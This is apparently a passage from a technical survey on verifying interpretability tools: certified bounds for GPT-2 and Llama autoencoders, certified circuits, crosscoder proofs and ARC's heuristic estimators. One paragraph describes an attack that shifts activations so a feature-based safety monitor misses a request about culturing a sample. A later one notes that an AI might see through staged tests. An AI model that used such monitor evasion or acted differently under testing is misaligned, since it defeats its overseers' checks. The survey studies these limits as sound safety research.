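A "difference network" compares the two networks over the box by running both on the same input and subtracting one output from the other. A general-purpose verifier called CORA then tries to prove that every output of the difference network lies between −δ and δ. CORA replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line plus an error range, so each of the two networks becomes a linear function plus an error range.

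Subtracting the linear parts first makes the bound much tighter. Suppose that for x between −1 and 1 the layer computes 3x, give or take 0.1, and the transcoder computes 2.9x, give or take 0.2. If we bound the outputs separately, each lies between −3.1 and 3.1, so the bound on their difference is 6.2. Subtracting first leaves 0.1x, give or take 0.3, which lowers the bound to 0.4.

The search for the smallest provable δ starts at 100, halves δ when the proof succeeds and doubles it when the proof fails, then narrows the gap between a value that failed and one that succeeded. A separate program looks for points in the box with a large error, which gives a lower limit on δ. The proof assistant Lean checked the steps that Ladner and Althoff added to the verifier's method.

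### Results for GPT-2

At layer 1, the typical certified δ for the sparse autoencoder is below 1. Rewording a sentence changes GPT-2's activity by a similar amount. The certified bound rises in later layers. The largest error the attack finds also rises, so the increase isn't just an effect of loose proofs. The bounds are generally worse for transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation rather than just copy their input.

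At layer 6, Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This lowered the median certified bound by about 90%, to 50.5, which implies it was around 500 before.

A bound of 50.5 is still very loose compared with the box. The median box at layer 6 extends only 0.69 from its centre in its widest direction, so a function that ignored its input and always returned the centre would have an error of at most 0.69. This constant function isn't a rival interpretation, because it would need a new centre for each sentence, while the autoencoder is one network for all sentences. But because the constant function's error is so far below 50.5, the certificate doesn't establish that the autoencoder tracks any of the differences between paraphrases.

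Part of the looseness arises because the verifier has to allow for every feature that can be active somewhere in the box. Before retraining, that is about 8,400 of the 24,576 features, although only about 74 are active on an unchanged sentence. Retraining lowers these figures to about 5,600 and 14.

A test with boxes of equal width in all directions shows how quickly the bound grows:

| Distance from centre to side | Median δ, original autoencoder | Median δ, retrained |
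|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The paraphrase boxes give much smaller bounds than the last row, so they must be far narrower than 0.69 in most directions.

For the smallest box, retraining makes the bound nearly three times as loose. This box contains little besides the original sentence, so the retrained autoencoder probably copies ordinary activity less accurately. An increase this large suggests that the loss of accuracy may be substantial, although Ladner and Althoff describe it as slight and as a familiar tradeoff for robustness.

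Ladner and Althoff also tested larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B. For its layer 1 autoencoder, which has 131,072 features, the median certified bound δ is 0.225 for one-word changes, about 4 times the median error of 0.055 found by attack. For full rephrasings, the bound is 1.935, about 10 times the attack's 0.187. The true worst error could be larger than the attack found. They report that the gap between the bound and the attack's error is wider for Llama than for GPT-2. They attribute this mainly to the design of Llama's autoencoder, which keeps only the 32 features with the highest inputs, so the verifier has to allow for many possible selections.

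### Which features are certain to stay active

Someone reading a feature's label wants to know whether the feature would still be active if the sentence were worded differently. Ladner and Althoff certify this for the 20 most active features. A feature's input is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, so its exact range over the box is easy to compute. The feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach the lowest value in its range.

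Only two or three of the 20 features in the layer-6 autoencoder pass this test, and retraining hardly changes the number. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, whose next-word prediction changes for 21% of one-word paraphrases. That is a reasonable partial explanation, but the test is also pessimistic because it compares the feature's lowest value in the box with every rival's highest, even if these values don't occur at the same point.

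The attacks give an upper limit on how many features stay active. For one-word changes, the attack on GPT-2's autoencoder leaves eight or nine of the top 20 features in place at the worst layer. The other replacement layers tested, across five families of models, keep more.

The paper opens with the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." Four of the eight features that this request activates most in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder concern biology. The attack alters the request so that all four drop out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on these features would block the original request but miss the altered one.

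The attack is weaker evidence than this description suggests. The permitted change was a word swap, such as "someone" for "somebody", but the attack searched the whole set of activity patterns spanned by the paraphrases, so the pattern it found may not belong to any sentence. The example therefore shows that the features are fragile near the sentence, but not that a user could hide the request by swapping a word.

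The certificates have the same limitation. To build a box, Ladner and Althoff first have to run GPT-2 on the paraphrases. Running the autoencoder on the recorded activity would then give its exact worst error over those paraphrases, with far less work than the proof. The proof also covers the other points in the box, but these may not correspond to any text. A combination of synonyms that they never ran can also fall outside the box.

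### From one layer to the whole model

Covering the points in between would be useful if the certificates for successive layers could be joined. Currently, each layer gets a new box built from recorded activity. Carrying one set of sentences through the model would make the box too large, because errors compound from layer to layer.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately. If every possible output of each block lies inside the box assumed for the next block's inputs, the separate guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole model. They say their current boxes are a bit too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

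The table above suggests that this factor matters a lot. Enlarging the box from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the retrained autoencoder's median bound from 95 to 18,102. The paraphrase boxes have a different shape, so their bounds may grow by a different factor, but closing the gap by enlarging the boxes alone seems unlikely to leave an informative bound. The other options are to give the verifier more time or to retrain the language model so that its activity varies less, though the guarantee would then apply to the retrained model.

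Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that, even with a complete set of certificates, a replacement layer can match the original closely and still have no separate feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

### Circuits that a verifier has checked

Hadad and colleagues certify circuits instead of replacement layers. A circuit keeps some of a network's components and fixes the rest at constant values, which is called patching. In the small image networks they study, the components are individual neurons or convolutional filters (small pattern detectors applied across an image).

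They prove two kinds of guarantee. An input guarantee sets the removed components to zero and requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every small change to the image. A patching guarantee keeps the image fixed and lets the removed components take any values they would take together on a slightly different image. This answers the objection that zero, or any other fixed value, is arbitrary.

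The verifier is α,β-CROWN. For an input guarantee, it receives the full network and the circuit side by side with a shared input, much like the difference network for GPT-2. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and works backwards from the last layer, removing a component whenever the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee.

For comparison, they ran the same search with a cheaper test that only compares outputs on the images themselves. Each circuit had to work for three images of the same kind. The results for the input guarantee were:

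| Network's task | Components | Size, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that meet the guarantee | Size, certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Position on a runway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

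(The number of neurons for handwritten digits is the sum of the layer sizes, 13, 11 and 10. One of the paper's tables gives 31.)

The certified circuits all meet the guarantee because the search never removes a component without a proof, so the informative result is how often the sampled circuits fail. These take less than a second to find and are nearly as small as the certified ones, but between half and nine-tenths of them stop matching the network under some tiny change to the image (at most 0.01 per pixel for handwritten digits).

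With larger input changes, the circuits simplify the network very little. When each pixel in the digit images can change by 0.05, the certified circuit keeps 29 of the 34 neurons on average. None of the sampled circuits meets that guarantee.

Obtaining patching guarantees took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. For handwritten digits, the certified circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 19 or 20 for the sampled ones. For small photographs, both methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters.

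The tolerance also matters because a digit circuit's logit for the correct answer can differ from the network's by up to 2, which could change the prediction when the margin is small. Hadad and colleagues therefore tried another criterion, which requires the circuit to keep half of the network's original lead over the runner-up. Under this criterion, the certified circuits had 12 neurons on average and the sampled ones had 5, and 73% of the sampled circuits met the guarantee.

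Removing components one at a time can leave useless ones behind. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both doesn't, so the search may keep the pair. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the verifier checks both guarantees together and two conditions hold. First, the changes allowed for patching must include those allowed for the input. Second, any mixture of activity from different permitted images must be attainable. The second condition is demanding because the activity of later layers depends on that of earlier ones.

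A certified circuit lists the parts of the network that are sufficient for inputs near three images, but it does not show what those parts compute.

### Proofs built from crosscoders

Researchers who work on compact proofs have sketched a more ambitious use of learned features, in which the features would help to prove that a language model predicts text well. The proof would cover a fixed collection of texts:

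1. List the active features for every position in every text.
2. Use the crosscoder to turn the features into the last layer's activity, then into scores for the next word, and calculate the average loss.
3. Bound the distance between the crosscoder's version of the first layer and the model's real input.
4. Bound the distance at each later layer, using the bound for the layer before it.

As in other compact proofs, finding the features in step 1 doesn't count towards the proof's length, and wrong features only loosen the bound. Crosscoders suit this plan better than separate autoencoders because they use the same features to describe every layer. Separate autoencoders would also require an account of how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

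The proof could save computation in step 4 by avoiding the brute-force check, which runs the whole model on every text to calculate the exact distance. The shortcut is to assume that features pass through each layer independently, so that the layer's response to several features is close to the sum of its responses to each one.

Whether this holds for ReLU depends on the signs of the features' contributions. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron's input, the neuron outputs 5 when they arrive together, and its separate outputs also sum to 5. If they contribute 3 and −2, the neuron outputs 1 when they arrive together, but its separate outputs are 3 and 0. The discrepancy is 2, the size of the smaller contribution, so with 3 and −0.1 it would be 0.1. Attention needs a different assumption, that each attention unit behaves as if only its most strongly active feature were present.

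If the features don't interact, a program can follow each feature through the model once and get a tight bound, with work proportional to the number of features. If they do interact, the program has to allow for an error from each pair. Fifty active features form 1,225 pairs, so an allowance of 0.01 per pair adds up to about 12 at a single neuron. Strong interactions therefore make the bound vacuous. Grouping texts on which the model behaves similarly would tighten the bound, but with one text per group the proof is the same as the brute-force check.

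Checking all the pairs takes about as much work as running the model once for each pair of features. With the 24,576 features in the GPT-2 replacement layers, that is about 600 million runs, so the proof could be shorter than brute force only for a collection of more than about 600 million words. The proof would also have to calculate next-word scores for every position, as the model does in its last step.

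### Neighbourhoods and whole input domains

| | Inputs covered | Cost | Tightness | Role of the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-addition bound | All 3,481 pairs | One pass over 512 neurons and 59 points, given their frequencies and phases | 11 to 16 times the true error | Shortens the proof |
| Replacement layers | A box around one sentence's activity, at one layer | Typically 1.4 minutes per box | 4 to 10 times the largest error found (Llama, layer 1) | Is the thing checked |
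| Circuits | Small changes to three images | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit | Tolerance fixed in advance | Is the thing checked |
| Crosscoder proof | Every text in a fixed collection | Grows with the square of the number of features | Depends on how strongly features interact | Is meant to shorten the proof |

The modular-addition bound covers every input because the inputs only shift and reshape a curve whose steepness has a known limit. Nobody has found a comparable description of how sentences vary, so the certificates for GPT-2 start from one sentence and its neighbours. A vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten symbols, far too many to certify one neighbourhood at a time.

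Replacement layers and circuits also make verification harder. Each of GPT-2's MLP layers has 3,072 neurons, and checking a transcoder means analysing its 24,576 features as well. Checking a circuit likewise means verifying the full network and the circuit together. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the main step in checking one box takes about 14.5 billion multiplications, as many as running the autoencoder on 384 inputs.

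This extra work could be useful if someone then used the simpler description to prove something about the original network. For example, if a circuit's logit always stays within 2 of the network's and never falls below 5, the network's logit never falls below 3. But proving that the circuit matches the network already requires analysing the full network over the same images, and a verifier that can do that can usually bound the network's logit directly.

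## Estimating a layer's average output where no proof is available

A guarantee has to hold even if every unexplained part of a network has the worst possible effect. In the attention layer that picks the largest number, this requirement made the bound on the structureless remainders far too loose, so Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the remainders' typical effect instead. The estimate is still computed from the weights, but under the assumption that unexplained parts are unrelated to each other unless someone finds a connection.

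### Worst-case and typical error

Suppose a calculation leaves out n small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 0.01n. To find the typical size of the sum, square it:

(e₁ + … + eₙ)² = Σ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different errors. The n squares add up to 0.0001n whatever the signs are. The n(n−1) products are each +0.0001 or −0.0001, and if the signs are independent, they average out to zero. The squared sum is then 0.0001n on average, so the sum itself is typically about 0.01√n.

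| Number of errors | Worst case | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The estimate depends entirely on the products of pairs of errors. If two errors have the same sign slightly more often than opposite signs, so that each product averages 1% of its full size, the effect is too small to notice in a single pair. But 10,000 errors have almost 100 million such products, and together they raise the typical sum from 1 to about 10.

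### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning precise. When nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, their default is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Anyone who later finds a connection can revise the estimate.

Number theorists already reason this way. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate for x and x + 2 both being prime is 1/ln²N. Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises this estimate by about 30%. The default is badly wrong for x and x + 1, where it also gives 1/ln²N, because one of the two is always even. It fails more subtly for a³ + b³ = c³. This equation has no solution in positive whole numbers, but the default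 gives a probability of 1 that it has one, because it treats possible solutions as independent when every large one would have to come from a smaller one.

Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance, which the estimated probability includes, from the possibility of an undiscovered connection, which it doesn't.

A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Unlike a sound verifier's bound, the guess can be wrong, and even a valid argument can make it worse. If three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1, which is further from the true sum if the other two are −1.

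Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as accepting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no program with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, found little other work that tries to formalise such estimates.

The doubled waves in the modular-addition layer show how far off an estimate can be when the estimator misses a relation. Suppose each of 116 equally weighted neurons has a doubled wave a fifth as high as its main wave. When the two inputs are equal, the doubled waves can change the correct answer's logit through the x/2 half of ReLU by at most 0.63, in units where the main integral is 0.67. If their phases were unrelated to the main phases, the change would typically be about 0.03. Because the phases are related, it is about 0.31. An estimator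 that assumed the phases were independent would underestimate the change by a factor of ten until someone pointed out the relation.

### The average output of a random network

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC reported an estimator that, for one kind of network, beats the usual method of running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Their paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studies networks with n inputs and L hidden layers of n ReLU neurons each. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, as at the start of training.

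The goal is to estimate each output's average when the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The weights are fixed, so the estimate is for one particular network, not an average over many networks. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so no brute-force check is possible.

Estimating the average from N random inputs gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/N. Reducing this error to ε² takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, so the total number of steps is proportional to n²/ε².

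### Passing a distribution through the layers

The estimator never runs the network on an input. It passes an approximate description of the whole distribution from layer to layer. The simplest version tracks one mean for each neuron and a single average variance:

1. Start with means of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Multiply the means by the weight matrix. For each neuron's variance, multiply the average variance by the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights.
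3. Treat each neuron's input as normally distributed with that mean and variance, and calculate the exact mean and variance of its ReLU output.
4. Average these variances into one number and go on to the next layer.
5. After the last matrix, return the means.

Step 2 assumes that neurons are independent, so it ignores any tendency for them to be active together. Suppose a neuron's input is ReLU(x) − ReLU(y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables. Each ReLU output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68, so step 3 estimates an average output of 0.33. The true average is 0.28, and the estimate is too high because the difference isn't quite normally distributed. If x and y are instead always equal, the neuron's input is always 0 and its true average output is 0, but the estimate is still 0.33.

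The next version also tracks the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how they vary together. This lowers the second estimate from 0.33 to 0.17. More elaborate versions track cumulants, which extend the mean and covariance to groups of three or more neurons. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order on are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far the neurons' activity is from normal. Multiplying by a matrix changes cumulants by a simple rule. For ReLU, the method approximates the function by polynomials and adds up the most important terms of an exact series. K is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks.

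Wide random networks suit this approach. A neuron's input is nearly normal because it is a sum of many terms with random weights. The covariance between two neurons' inputs in the first layer is a sum of n products, each about 2/n in size with a random sign. For n = 256 it is typically 0.125, though it would be about 1.3 if all the signs agreed. The terms the method drops involve powers of such small numbers.

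The same shortcut fails for a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, because it isn't small. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculate such terms separately and, for odd K, track one summary number of the next order. When they left out both corrections, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

The method is exact for a network with a single hidden layer, trained or not, as long as the network's inputs are normally distributed. Each hidden neuron's input is then also normal, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, even if the neurons are not independent. The approximation begins with the second layer, because its inputs no longer have a known simple distribution.

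### The theorem

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. The basic version takes a number of steps proportional to nᴷ⁺¹. For K ≥ 3, storing the cumulants in a compressed form makes the number of steps proportional to nᴷ instead.

Because K is a whole number, the method often has to compute a more accurate answer than requested. Allowing for this, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the basic version reaches an error of ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling. If ε² is at most proportional to 1/n², the compressed version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster.

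The theorem also requires that the number of layers stay fixed while the width grows, and that ε shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. The activation functions have to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers expect that more work would remove this condition. The error is an average over random weights, and the constants are unspecified, so the theorem doesn't bound the error for any single network or at any particular width.

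### Experiments with ReLU networks

The experiments used ReLU and widths from 4 to 256. For the true averages, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, the compressed versions compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
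| 8 | Squared error larger than sampling's once K reaches 4 |

Sampling's squared error is proportional to 1/N, so sampling would need a hundred times as many operations to match a method whose squared error is a hundred times smaller. Spreading the sample points more evenly improved sampling only by a factor of 1 to 10.

The method's advantage over sampling is measured in counted operations, and the count leaves out redundant work that the current program still does. Measured by running time, the method often does worse than sampling, though it still does better for networks with two hidden layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that nobody has seriously tried to optimise the program.

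In another test, the last ReLU was replaced by a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of a rare event. With 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. For a similar number of operations, the estimator had a relative error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about 2 in a million. It remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

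### Deeper networks

The estimator's error increases with depth, unlike sampling's. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's squared error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, and their measurements roughly support this. For K = 3, doubling L would then make the squared error eight times as large.

ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and has opened a public contest to improve them. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive.

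*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's unreviewed survey that is partly the work of a language model, reports that the gain from ARC's own method with K = 3 fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. It also reports that a method that tracks only the first two orders has about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. So even for random weights, estimation doesn't yet replace sampling in deep networks.

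### Trained and adversarially chosen weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe handling trained networks as a key unsolved problem, along with handling networks whose weights an adversary has chosen. Training creates relations between neurons, and the important ones may be high-order ones that the method drops. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights, followed by a nonlinear output function. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

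In one small experiment, a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising the error given by the estimator. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues propose splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part. In the modular-addition layer, the structured part would include the main and doubled waves, and the presumption of independence would apply only to the waves without a visible pattern. For larger networks, ARC wants a program to build the explanation during training, and accepts that the explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people.

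ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation that would let an estimator match the accuracy of sampling in the same running time. The estimator wouldn't have to check the explanation, which ARC argues is acceptable because the program producing it would have observed the network's training. But an estimator that relies on a false explanation can give a wrong answer.

ARC also lists the need for a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages ChatGPT receives, which don't follow a formula and are known only through examples.

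### Rare failures

The best argument for estimation is that there may be no other way to get an answer. A proof has to rule out every possible connection, while an estimate only has to account for those already found. Christiano and colleagues expect formal proof to be impossible for many of the complex questions that arise in machine learning. Sampling isn't a substitute when failures are too rare to appear in a sample, and ARC adds that a highly intelligent AI system might not be fooled by staged tests.

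ARC illustrates the possible reduction in sampling with a failure that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million samples, while observing the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸.

In the same example, ARC supposes that an understanding of the system has established that the three events are independent. If the estimator only assumes independence, and a single cause in fact triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. People want guarantees mainly to protect against failures of this kind, and an adversary choosing the weights would look for the connections that the estimator misses.

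An average also gives little information about individual inputs. The network that adds modulo 59 has 3,481 possible input pairs, so a proven failure rate below 1 in 3,481 would mean that it never fails. An estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 wouldn't rule out a failure, because the estimate could be too low.
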